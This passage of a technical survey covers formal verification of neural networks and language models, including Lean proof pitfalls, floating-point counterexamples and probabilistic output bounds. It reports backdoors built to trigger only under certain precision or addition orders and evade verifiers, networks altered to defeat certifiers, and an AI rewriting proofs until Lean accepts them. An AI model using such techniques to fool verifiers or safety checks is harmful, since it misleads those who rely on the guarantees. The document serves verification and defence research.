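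Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of these cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not confirmed the main result. OpenAI never said that the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

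Reading the statement can take a long time. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. He writes that the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since many mistakes in the definitions would have made it false. The proof is evidence, but Karazoupis's example shows that it does not rule out mistakes that leave the statement provable.

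A written proof needs to be checked separately from its Lean translation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system asked to translate a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The theorem is then proved, but the original argument may still contain an error. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to its written proof. Readers can rely on the Lean version for the result, but if they want to reuse the written argument, they cannot assume that Lean has checked it.

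Compiling the code can also be difficult. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of his files, because compiling Lean code can run programs that delete files.

Axioms matter because a proof can assume what it was supposed to establish. Someone could declare "this network is robust" as an axiom and derive the theorem from it in one line. Lean's comparator tool guards against this. It takes a file with the intended theorem, a separate file with the proof, and a list of permitted axioms, and it can also run nanoda, an extra checker. Lean's later release notes in effect recommend using the extra checker, since some of the kernel bugs fixed in 2026 could also make comparator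 accept an invalid proof when it ran without one.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's questions to the website's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them, and all the problems it found were outside the proofs. Thirteen statements on the website claimed more than the files proved, and two files no longer compiled with the newest version of Lean. A library update had also made eight theorems depend on a standard Lean axiom that their pages did not list.

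### A checklist

Someone who has to decide whether to rely on a proof about a model can work through these steps:

1. Read the formal statement and any definitions that do not come from a well-tested library. Try it on cases with known answers, including a network that ought to fail.
2. Find out whether "proved" comes with a certificate. If it doesn't, look up the verifier's record on problems with planted counterexamples, and run a second verifier that calculates its bounds differently.
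3. Run the certificate checker or compile the proof on your own machine, in a sandbox if you do not trust whoever supplied it.
4. List the axioms and look for any that assume part of the conclusion.
5. Recheck the proof with an independently written kernel, after updating both kernels.
6. Rerun any counterexample with exact limits on the input, and note by how much the output breaks the property. If the margin is tiny, try it on the hardware that will run the model.
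7. Record the version of every tool, and repeat the check after an update.

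## Making the proof cover the program that actually runs

Most verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact, so their proofs may not hold for a product that rounds its results.

Ordinary 32-bit numbers have 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 they can represent only even whole numbers, so the processor rounds 16,777,217 back to 16,777,216. The result of a sum then depends on the order of the steps:

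(16777216 + 1) − 16777216 = 0
1 + (16777216 − 16777216) = 1

In exact arithmetic both lines equal 1. Each unit of a network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and a graphics processor splits such sums into parts that it computes in parallel. The order of addition can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of images in a batch. According to *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking neural-network computations, scheduling can also change results between runs. Special libraries can make the results reproducible, but they are slower and take engineering effort.

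### Counterexamples caused by rounding

The differences are usually tiny, so they matter only when an answer is very close to changing. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases. They trained small networks to recognise MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed integer programming.

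One attack on MIPVerify starts with an image that the verifier has proved robust and adjusts its brightness until the proof only just succeeds. It then uses the verifier to find the nearby image for which the network's answer is closest to changing. Finally, it makes tiny random changes to that image, staying within the permitted distance, until the running program gives a different answer.

They tried this on 32 images from each dataset, using five PyTorch methods for computing the network's convolution layers. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that changed the answer, although the verifier had reported that no such image existed. They succeeded in half of the cases that used the Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the other methods but rounds less accurately.

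Jia and Rinard reject the use of a safety margin, such as verifying a change of 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999. They argue that nothing guarantees the margin is large enough, and that a dishonest developer can design a network that magnifies rounding errors. They built one to defeat CROWN, whose looser bounds had protected it from the borderline images. CROWN proved that one unit of this network was always inactive, but rounding could activate the unit and change the answer in all five implementations.

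### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the network's output in exact arithmetic. It is *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output the deployed program could produce. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic gives only theoretical soundness.

On a computer, sound interval arithmetic rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. If the verifier evaluates the sum above as 1 + (16,777,216 − 16,777,216), every step is exact and the resulting interval contains only the true value, 1. A program that computes (1 + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 instead outputs 0, which is outside that interval. If the verifier follows the program's order, it places 16,777,217 between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, and the final interval runs from 0 to 2, which contains both results.

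Szász and colleagues proved that the interval computed by interval arithmetic always contains the exact value. They also proved that it contains the program's result if it is computed with the same order of operations and precision as the program. If the program may use any order, however, some inputs and orders produce a result outside the interval. The same problem affects zonotopes and line-based methods such as CROWN. Sorting the numbers by size before adding them does not solve it, and they suspect that finding the order with the lowest result is NP-hard.

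To test real verifiers, the researchers planted backdoors in a digit classifier. Each backdoor changed the network's answers only when the program used a particular precision or order of addition. Accuracy was 98.11% in an environment that didn't trigger the backdoor and 0.11% in one that did. With one of the backdoors, PyTorch on a graphics processor gave the right answers when it processed images ten at a time and the wrong ones when it processed them one at a time.

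They ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly and two members of the CROWN family. All of them detected the easiest backdoor, but none detected the one that depended on precision or the hardest of those that depended on order. That last one never activated in any of the eight environments they tried, so its danger is partly theoretical. The attacks require control over the network's weights, so they matter most to someone verifying a network from an untrusted source.

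Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier, but they expect that one would need strong assumptions about the environment. If the program always adds in the same order, a verifier can copy that order along with the precision and rounding rules. Another option is to restrict the network's values to multiples of a fixed step. Jia and Rinard point out that if the step is more than twice the largest possible error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple removes the error. There is much less research on training and verifying such networks than on training and verifying ordinary ones.

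### A certifier with verified code

The code that checks robustness can also have bugs. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) wrote a small certifier and proved its code correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

The certifier uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how quickly the gap between two class scores can change as the image changes. Suppose the score for "stop" is higher than the score for "speed limit" by m. No change of size ε or less can reverse their order if

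m > L × ε

For example, if the lead is 3 and L = 5, every change smaller than 0.6 is safe, where the size of a change is the straight-line distance between the two images. L depends only on the weights, so the certifier computes it once per network by multiplying limits on how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. Checking an image then takes about eight milliseconds.

An earlier certifier of this kind, by Leino and colleagues, had come without verified code. Tobler and colleagues found three faults in it:

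- It could underestimate L when a layer had small weights. Repeatedly halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next leaves the network's function essentially unchanged, but it made the certifier report that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust. Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had called robust.
- It certified any output in which all the scores were equal, even though the smallest change can break a tie.
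- Rounding could reduce its estimate of L to zero, which made every output appear robust.

Its method also approached L from below, so stopping early could give too small a value even without these bugs. The Dafny certifier approaches L from above and calculates with exact fractions. Its proof takes some standard facts about vectors and matrices as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

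On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the new certifier certified 95.74% of test images, almost as many as the unverified one (95.76%). Computing L took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for one trained on CIFAR-10. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and its theorem still assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic.

### Accounting for the network's rounding

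Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, investigated whether this last assumption matters. L usually overestimates how sensitive a network is, but the resulting safety margin does not always absorb rounding errors. The counterexamples for normally trained networks involved changes of about two millionths or less. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found no counterexamples at the distances that Tobler and colleagues had used.

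A malicious developer can do much more damage. Murray altered the networks by adding large constants, which cancel out in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the verified certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000. Murray found counterexamples to 24 of those certificates, and to 370 (7.9%) of the certificates for a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network.

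Increasing L cannot fix this. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close together, so no value of L is valid for the running program. Murray's method applies L only to the exact network and calculates separate limits on the rounding errors. Let m̂(x) be the lead that the program computes for image x. If E₁ limits the rounding error in the lead at x, and E₂ limits it at every image within distance ε, then for each such image x′

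m̂(x′) ≥ m̂(x) − E₁ − Lε − E₂

The computed lead at x may exceed the exact lead there by up to E₁. The exact lead may fall by up to Lε between x and x′, and the computed lead at x′ may be up to E₂ below the exact lead there. If the computed lead at x is greater than E₁ + Lε + E₂ for every rival class, the program gives x′ the same class as x. The method also checks that no number in the calculation becomes too large for the format.

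The limits on rounding error come from a standard result that holds for any order of addition, so they should cover the reordering that Szász and colleagues exploited, provided the precision is known. Murray's Rocq proof covers only left-to-right addition.

Accounting for rounding errors reduces the number of images that can be certified. The table gives the percentage of test images that were both correctly classified and certified, for networks running with 32-bit numbers. It compares Murray's certifier with ERAN, a verifier that includes DeepPoly and accounts for rounding in its own way.

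| Dataset | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, with rounding | ERAN, exact arithmetic | ERAN, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST (characters, 62 classes) | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST (characters, 47 classes) | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

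The comparison favours ERAN in two ways. ERAN had to cover a smaller region around each image, and Murray deliberately undercounted ERAN's rounding errors because ERAN's own 32-bit setting proved almost nothing on four of the five networks. Murray's figures benefit from an extra measurement before deployment, when the developer can run the network once per image with 64-bit numbers and use the result to tighten the limits. Without this step, the CIFAR-10 figure falls to 16.96%.

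CIFAR-10 lost the most because rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and its images, as lists of numbers, are large compared with the change that the certificate allows. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture and lost less than one percentage point. Rounding did not lower either tool's results with 64-bit numbers, but neither tool certified any images with 16-bit numbers, a common format for large language models.

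Another approach is to translate the network into C and check it with a general program verifier that models each rounding step. Murray notes that program verifiers solve few of the problems in the benchmark from *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, whose networks have up to 170,000 parameters.

Murray's method computes L for the CIFAR-10 network in about 20 seconds instead of 19 hours. Rocq has checked the theory, but the certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Tobler and colleagues' program is verified but, unlike Murray's, doesn't account for the network's rounding. A verified program that accounts for rounding is still future work.

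### Other ways the two programs can differ

Even without rounding, the steps between training and deployment can change what a network computes. George and colleagues describe many ordinary bugs of this kind, which are hard to notice because the program still runs and produces plausible output.

- **Export.** Some tools record the operations that the network performs during a sample run, so they can miss a branch that the sample did not take. File formats also come in versions that may define an operation differently.
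- **Preprocessing.** A car's software crops, resizes and rescales each camera image before the network receives it. If the proof assumes colour values from 0 to 1 and the product supplies values from 0 to 255, the proof concerns the wrong inputs.
- **Padding and masks.** A convolution layer needs values beyond the edge of the image, and filling the border with zeros gives different results from repeating the edge pixels. In a language model, a wrong mask can let later words influence the prediction of earlier ones.
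- **Array shapes.** Software often stretches a small array to fit a larger one. If a classifier with 43 classes processes 43 images at once, it could add the 43 bias terms across the images instead of the classes without raising an error.
- **Quantisation.** Developers often compress weights to 8-bit numbers to save memory, which produces a different function. The proof must then concern the compressed network, or a second proof must limit how far its outputs differ from the original's.
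- **Fused GPU code.** Libraries merge several operations into one for speed, which can change the order of the calculation. Murray's theory does not yet cover fused operations.

The choice of runtime can also matter. Murray's experiments avoided TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, because its 32-bit code replaces extremely small numbers with zero, which the main theory does not allow.

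Developers can catch many of these mistakes by running the verified network and the deployed program on the same raw camera images and comparing the outputs. Agreement on a few thousand images does not prove that the two always agree, but a wrong padding rule or colour scale would probably show up quickly.

### Machine-learning software in a proof assistant

Writing the software inside a proof assistant removes some of these gaps, because the program and the theorem can use the same definitions. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) did this in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* with Certigrad, a training system written in Lean. They wanted to rule out bugs in training code, which are hard to find because noisy data or an unsuitable design can also make a network learn poorly.

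Training depends on the *gradient*, which describes how the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. Even a short formula for a gradient can be wrong. As an example, Selsam and colleagues consider the function log(1 + eˣ) and a program that claims to compute its derivative as 1/(1 + eˣ). When the user tries to prove the program correct, Lean reduces the problem to

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

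This is false for every x except 0, so the proof is impossible. The right-hand side is the correct derivative, which the programmer can use to fix the mistake.

Certigrad handles networks in which some steps are random, so the gradient it computes varies from run to run. Its main theorem is that these gradients are *unbiased*, meaning that their average over the random choices equals the true gradient of the average loss:

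E[computed gradient] = ∇ E[loss]

A single computed gradient can still be far from the true one.

Certigrad's proof assumes many facts about real numbers, integrals and derivatives as axioms. Selsam and colleagues warn that one false axiom, perhaps one missing a condition, could make it possible to prove anything. The theorem is about exact numbers, but the program uses rounded ones and leaves matrix operations to Eigen, an unverified C++ library. Lean checks the proof before the program runs, so the proof does not slow training. Certigrad trained an image-generating network on MNIST with performance comparable to TensorFlow's.

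TorchLean, George and colleagues' newer framework, covers much more of modern machine learning. It turns a network into a graph of operations, each with a fixed mathematical definition. Lean can evaluate this graph with real numbers for proofs, with a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit numbers for execution, or with intervals for bounds. All three uses share the same graph, so nothing has to be exported from one to another. Lean also rejects networks with mismatched array shapes before they run.

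TorchLean's theorem about *backpropagation*, the standard method of computing gradients, covers any correctly formed graph G whose individual operations have correct derivative rules. If F is the function that G computes, x is the input and v gives a weight to each output, then

backprop(G, x, v) = (DF(x))ᵀ v

where DF(x) is the matrix of F's derivatives at x. The right-hand side is the gradient of the weighted sum of the outputs. The theorem applies to exact real numbers, and operations such as the ReLU need extra conditions because the ReLU has no derivative at zero.

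TorchLean can run operations faster on a graphics processor (GPU) through code outside Lean. George and colleagues state what each operation should compute, but they test the GPU code instead of proving that it matches. The GPU code is therefore part of the trusted base for any claim about a program that uses it. TorchLean includes theorems about the method behind FlashAttention, a fused way of computing a transformer's attention step, but not about the GPU code that implements it.

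Using Lean's exact model of 32-bit arithmetic avoids this problem but is slow. One stage of an experiment on training a controller took about 1,212 seconds in this mode, roughly 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 seconds it took in PyTorch.

TorchLean's built-in verification is also weaker than specialised tools. On 30 competition-style statements about a digit classifier, its own methods proved six, while an external version of α-CROWN reported 13 as safe. TorchLean does not accept external results until Lean has rechecked the bounds. Even Lean's checks in this experiment used the processor's floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's kernel cannot verify.

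Other projects focus on particular networks or on theory. Brucker and Stell (2023) built tools for importing trained networks into Isabelle and proving properties of them. *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk, 2025) uses about 16,000 lines of Lean to study two classic kinds of recurrent network. A Hopfield network stores patterns as stable states, and textbooks state that updating its units one at a time always leads to a stable state. Writing the proof in Lean revealed that this claim was missing a fairness condition on the update order. For example, if a unit is never updated, the network may settle in a state that updating that unit would change.

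### Why correct training code can produce a wrong model

Certigrad's theorem guarantees that the gradients are correct on average for whatever loss the developer chose. If 200 stop signs in the training data are labelled "yield", correct gradients will push the traffic-sign classifier towards repeating that mistake. The theorem does not guarantee that training will converge, that the resulting network will be accurate or robust, or that it will work on photographs from another country.

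Verified training code still helps with diagnosis. If the classifier performs badly, its developers can check the data, the network design, the training settings and numerical errors instead of looking for a wrong derivative. To establish that the classifier is robust, they need a separate proof about the trained weights, in the number format the car will use.

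## What can be proved about language models and their outputs

A language model is also a fixed function, but it is much harder to verify than the traffic-sign classifier. Given a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, it calculates a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, usually partly at random, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a 500-token answer takes 500 runs.

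*CluCERT* (2025), a paper on certifying language models by sampling, lists the main practical obstacles to ordinary verification: the number of parameters, the computation required and the lack of access to many models' internals. The number of possible inputs is another obstacle. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and each has 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers of the same length. Limiting the length makes the problem decidable, but no computer could try every combination. Finally, nobody has a formula for "harmful" or "true", so even a verifier with unlimited computing power would have no postcondition to check for either property.

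### Small transformers under small changes

The attention steps of transformers are difficult to bound. An attention step scores how much one token should draw on another by multiplying numbers that both depend on the input and adding up the products. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

A verifier has to enclose each product between flat surfaces, much as it encloses a ReLU between straight lines. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, two upper limits are

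qk ≤ q − k + 1
qk ≤ k − q + 1

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The first limit gives 3 and the second gives the exact value. At q = −1 and k = 1, the first limit is exact and the second gives 3. An earlier method by Shi and colleagues (2020) always used the first limit. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) blend the two limits and adjust the blend for each product, as α-CROWN does with its slopes. They tested sentiment classifiers with up to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers, and let the numbers that represent one word change. With six layers, the largest change they could prove harmless was up to 3.6 times as large as before.

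Softmax causes a different problem because every weight depends on every score. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives a fast way to calculate softmax's exact worst case when each score has its own range, and proves that no method using only those ranges can give a tighter bound. In a test on artificial data, however, the share of cases it could certify fell from 18% with four tokens to 0.7% with 16 and zero with 32. The bounds are still loose partly because the method treats the scores as independent, a limitation similar to the barrier for methods that treat ReLU units separately.

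*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights have the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. If the ranges are considered separately, the first two weights could both be 0.5, so a verifier could not prove that the first is larger. But the three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

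A 2026 paper applied its verification method to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. For 20 of 50 texts, the method certified that small changes to the numbers representing the text would not change the model's most likely next token. For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, it certified only statements about which token an attention step weights most heavily, and each text took about 45 minutes. This is still a considerable advance, because a year earlier *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) had left out BERT, a model about as large as GPT-2 small, as intractable to verify.

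The GPT-2 results guarantee little about real text, however. The permitted changes were only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so each region contained no real input except the original. The calculation for the whole network also relies on an error estimate from sampled points, so it is not a strict proof. Zhang and colleagues doubled the estimate for safety and found no counterexample in 450 tests.

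Long inputs are easier to handle in some other designs. State-space models such as Mamba carry a memory of fixed size from token to token instead of looking back at the whole text. In the simplest case, each token updates a memory value h to ah + u. If a is always between 0 and 0.9 and u between −1 and 1, then h can never leave the range from −10 to 10, however long the text is, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10.

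In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) extend the idea to small models with several layers. Their method can certify an answer when a passage appears any number of times before the document, even if each copy is changed differently. It can also cover every text made from a given set of tokens, but in their tests this was informative mainly when the set contained a single token.

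### Accuracy over every possible input

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) came closer to proving an evaluation result. It proved lower bounds on a transformer's accuracy over every possible input, without running the model on all of them.

Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention layer, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to run them all and find each model's true accuracy. Running every input counts as a proof, but a very long one. To shorten it, the researchers studied how the models worked. Each model gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, then copied whatever it had attended to.

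One shorter proof uses a theorem that this type of network answers correctly on a sequence if it answers correctly on certain simpler ones, each with at most three different numbers (the original sequence's largest, its last and one other). That leaves about 64³ combinations of numbers to check. Even shorter proofs consider only pairs of numbers and assume the worst case for everything else.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy, average over 151 models |
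|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs of numbers, without averaging | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging in the last two rows reduces the precision lost by bounding parts of the model separately. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes z − y, where y is 0 or 10 and z is 0 or 1. The total is z, so its minimum is 0. But the separate minimums are 0 and −10, which add up to −10. If the verifier first averages the second part over z, it gets ½ − y, which it can add to the first part to get exactly ½. The rest of the second part is z − ½, which has a minimum of −½. These two bounds add up to 0, the true minimum.

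Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally gave looser limits. Among proofs of the same type, the limit was tighter when the simplified description of the model was more accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses such proofs to grade explanations of how a network works. It cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

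Errors that multiply from step to step make the method hard to scale. A simplified description leaves out small, apparently random parts of the network. In practice these mostly cancel out, but a proof has to cover the worst combination unless someone can explain why it cannot occur. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the limit on accuracy useless. They suspect that often no short explanation exists, and suggest estimating typical cases instead, but such estimates would not be proofs. Their task also had a simple formula for the right answer, which most questions to a chatbot lack.

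### The probability of an unacceptable answer

A verifier can study all the answers a model might give to a single prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates guaranteed limits on the probability that an answer meets a requirement. It works with much larger models than methods that bound a model's internal calculations, because it only requires running the model.

The user supplies a checker, a program that accepts or rejects any complete answer. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the first token has probability 0.5 and the second 0.6, for example, the two together have probability 0.3. BEAVER builds a tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and runs the checker on each answer that is complete. At any point

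accepted probability ≤ true probability of an acceptable answer ≤ 1 − rejected probability

Suppose the accepted answers so far have a total probability of 0.60 and the rejected ones 0.25. The true probability of an accepted answer then lies between 0.60 and 0.75, whatever the unexplored answers contain. The user can stop at any time and still have valid bounds.

BEAVER's search order is the most efficient for this purpose because it extends exactly the unfinished answers that any verifier would have to extend. Extending an answer can never raise its probability, so a verifier that must resolve everything above a chosen probability has to extend every unfinished answer above it.

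Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They called a prompt safe if at least 90% of the probability was on acceptable answers, and risky otherwise. The table covers 300 prompts per task. In the code task, a program scanned the completed code for known insecure patterns. In the toxicity task, an automatic classifier scored the text.

| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided |
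|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The prompts combined difficult requests with instructions designed to provoke bad answers, so the figures do not describe ordinary use. Each prompt took about two minutes. For comparison, the researchers built a verifier that drew random answers and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. Its limits were also valid, but BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky on the toxicity task. Random sampling is less efficient because it repeatedly draws the same likely answers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) presents another method, which gives only a lower limit on the probability of harmful output,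 so it can prove that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe.

The researchers also sampled chains of reasoning from two models that write out their reasoning before answering, and used BEAVER to analyse the answers that could follow each chain. In some chains, the model had drafted code that passed the security check. The final answer was still provably risky after 22% of these chains for one model and 49% for the other, which someone reading only the reasoning would have missed.

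These guarantees apply only to the checker's definition of a bad answer. If the toxicity classifier misses a veiled insult, BEAVER counts the insult as acceptable. The guarantees also assume that the software samples from the model's unmodified probabilities and that the answer is short. Answers were limited to 32 tokens in the code and toxicity tasks, and to 16 in a third task about leaked email addresses.

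Longer answers are a serious obstacle. If each token had a probability of 0.9, a particular 32-token answer would have a probability of about 0.03, while one of 1,000 tokens would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. In the code and toxicity tasks, BEAVER ignored unfinished answers with a probability below 0.001, so it would abandon the 1,000-token answer after about 65 tokens. Almost all the probability would remain unresolved, leaving the upper and lower limits too far apart to be very informative.

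### Restricting what the model can write

*Constrained decoding* guarantees the format of an answer by restricting which tokens the software can pick. Before each choice, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer and sets the probability of all others to zero. If an answer must be "yes" or "no", and the model gives these probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the software rescales them to ⅔ and ⅓ and picks one. Developers also use this method to produce data files or code with correct syntax.

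The guarantee follows from the program that filters the tokens, so it holds for a model of any size, with any weights. It covers every completed answer, but an answer that reaches the length limit may stop in the middle of a valid structure. It doesn't cover content, so a perfectly formatted medical record can contain the wrong dose.

Constrained decoding can change which valid answer a model is most likely to produce. Suppose a valid answer can begin with A or B, and the model starts with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Without the constraint, it would complete a valid answer 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B, so about 91% of its valid answers would begin with B. With the constraint, it still starts with A 90% of the time, but is then forced into a continuation that it would otherwise rarely produce.

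Other proofs concern filters around a model. Erase-and-Check (Kumar et al., 2024, cited in Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi) deletes tokens from a prompt in many ways and runs a safety filter on each resulting version. If an attacker disguises a harmful prompt by adding no more tokens than the method can delete, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt. The system therefore catches the disguised prompt whenever the filter would have caught the original.

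Wadhwa and colleagues point out that such safeguards do not help once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone who runs the model can remove the safeguards.

### Proving the output instead of the model

For some tasks, a user can check a language model's output without proving anything about the model. The user can ask for code or mathematics together with a proof in a language such as Lean, and accept the result only if the proof passes the proof checker.

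De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk given in March, describes an example from the month before. A general-purpose AI system, with no special training in theorem proving, converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved this theorem about it:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

It holds for every compression level and for every file smaller than one gibibyte (2³⁰ bytes).

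The AI system's reliability no longer matters for this property, because Lean's kernel accepts a proof only if every step is valid, however many failed attempts came before it. The model's size does not matter either, because the computation needed to check a proof depends on the proof. The user still has to trust the kernel, the compiler and their own reading of the theorem.

The theorem does not guarantee that the program makes files smaller. A compressor that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it, if the decompressor did the same. The theorem also does not guarantee that the program is fast or that other zlib programs can read its output. The tests provide evidence about compatibility, but not a proof. The theorem does not apply to the original C code.

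Writing a complete specification is easier when a simple, slow program already does the job. De Moura wrote a three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a tree, then asked an AI system to write a version that avoids deep recursion and to prove that both give the same result. The system returned 70 lines of code and proof. A reader who is satisfied with the three-line version needs to check only the statement that the two functions agree.

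A language model can also write certificates for systems it did not build. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposed certificates for 51 benchmark systems, and an automatic logic solver or Lean checked them. The checks succeeded for 40 systems. Earlier methods succeeded for 19, under their own, sometimes looser, conditions. The 11 failures used computing time but produced no false guarantees.

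A language model's output can even be a neural network. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), language models write small networks from a specification, each with a certificate of the inputs and arithmetic for which the network is exact. The network can give wrong answers on other inputs without warning, so the developers recommend shipping it with a guard that checks each input first.

### Requests with no checkable answer

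This approach requires a formal statement of what counts as success. Tasks such as sorting a list, proving a theorem or showing that two programs agree have one, but most requests to a chatbot do not.

Advice on whether to accept a job depends on the person's priorities and on facts about the employer. Given the tax rules and both offers, a model could prove that one salary is higher after tax, but it could not prove that the person would be happier in that job. Judging an essay or summarising a dispute fairly raises a similar problem, because people disagree about the standard. Factual questions often have definite answers that no calculation can determine. A proof that a medicine is safe for a patient, for example, would need premises about the patient and the medicine, and Lean cannot check whether those premises are true.

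Actions are harder still to verify, because their results depend on things outside the computer. If an AI agent has to book a trip, a developer could write a small payment program and prove that it never spends more than €500, whatever instructions the agent sends. This guarantee would be useful and would not require trusting the agent. But the agent could still book the wrong week, and the proof does not cover what the airline does with the booking.

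## From a test score to a bound on the true error rate

When no proof is possible, claims about a chatbot's answers rest on tests. Probability theory can extend a test result to untested inputs, provided they come from the same source as the test inputs.

Suppose the traffic-sign classifier mislabels a fraction p of the images from some source. If a developer draws n test images independently from that source, the chance that the classifier gets every one right is

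(1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn)

If the true error rate is p and pn = 3, the chance of seeing no errors in n images is about 5%. A developer who sees none can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. For 3,000 images, that bound is about 0.1%.

The 95% describes the method, not the particular classifier. Suppose 1,000 developers each test a classifier on 3,000 images, and every classifier has a true error rate of 0.2%. About two or three developers will see no errors by luck and report an error rate of at most 0.1%. All of those bounds are false, but the method still meets its 95% guarantee because far fewer than 5% of the developers got a false bound.

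### Tests with some errors

Hoeffding's inequality handles tests in which the model makes mistakes. The chance that the true error rate exceeds the observed one by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% gives

t = √(ln 20 / 2n)

For 10,000 images, t is 1.2 percentage points. The classifier that got 9,612 right has an observed error rate of 3.88%, so its true error rate is at most 5.1% with 95% confidence. Halving t takes four times as many images.

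Hoeffding's inequality works for any score between 0 and 1, including partial credit, but this generality makes its bound loose. When every answer is either right or wrong, the Clopper–Pearson method from 1934 gives a tighter limit. It finds the value of p at which the chance of 388 or fewer errors is only 5%. That value is about 4.2%. When there are no errors, the method gives the 3/n rule.

| Test images | Limit on the error rate after no errors | Hoeffding margin, one model | Hoeffding margin, best of 100 models |
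|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 12.2 points | 19.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3.9 points | 6.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 1.2 points | 1.9 points |
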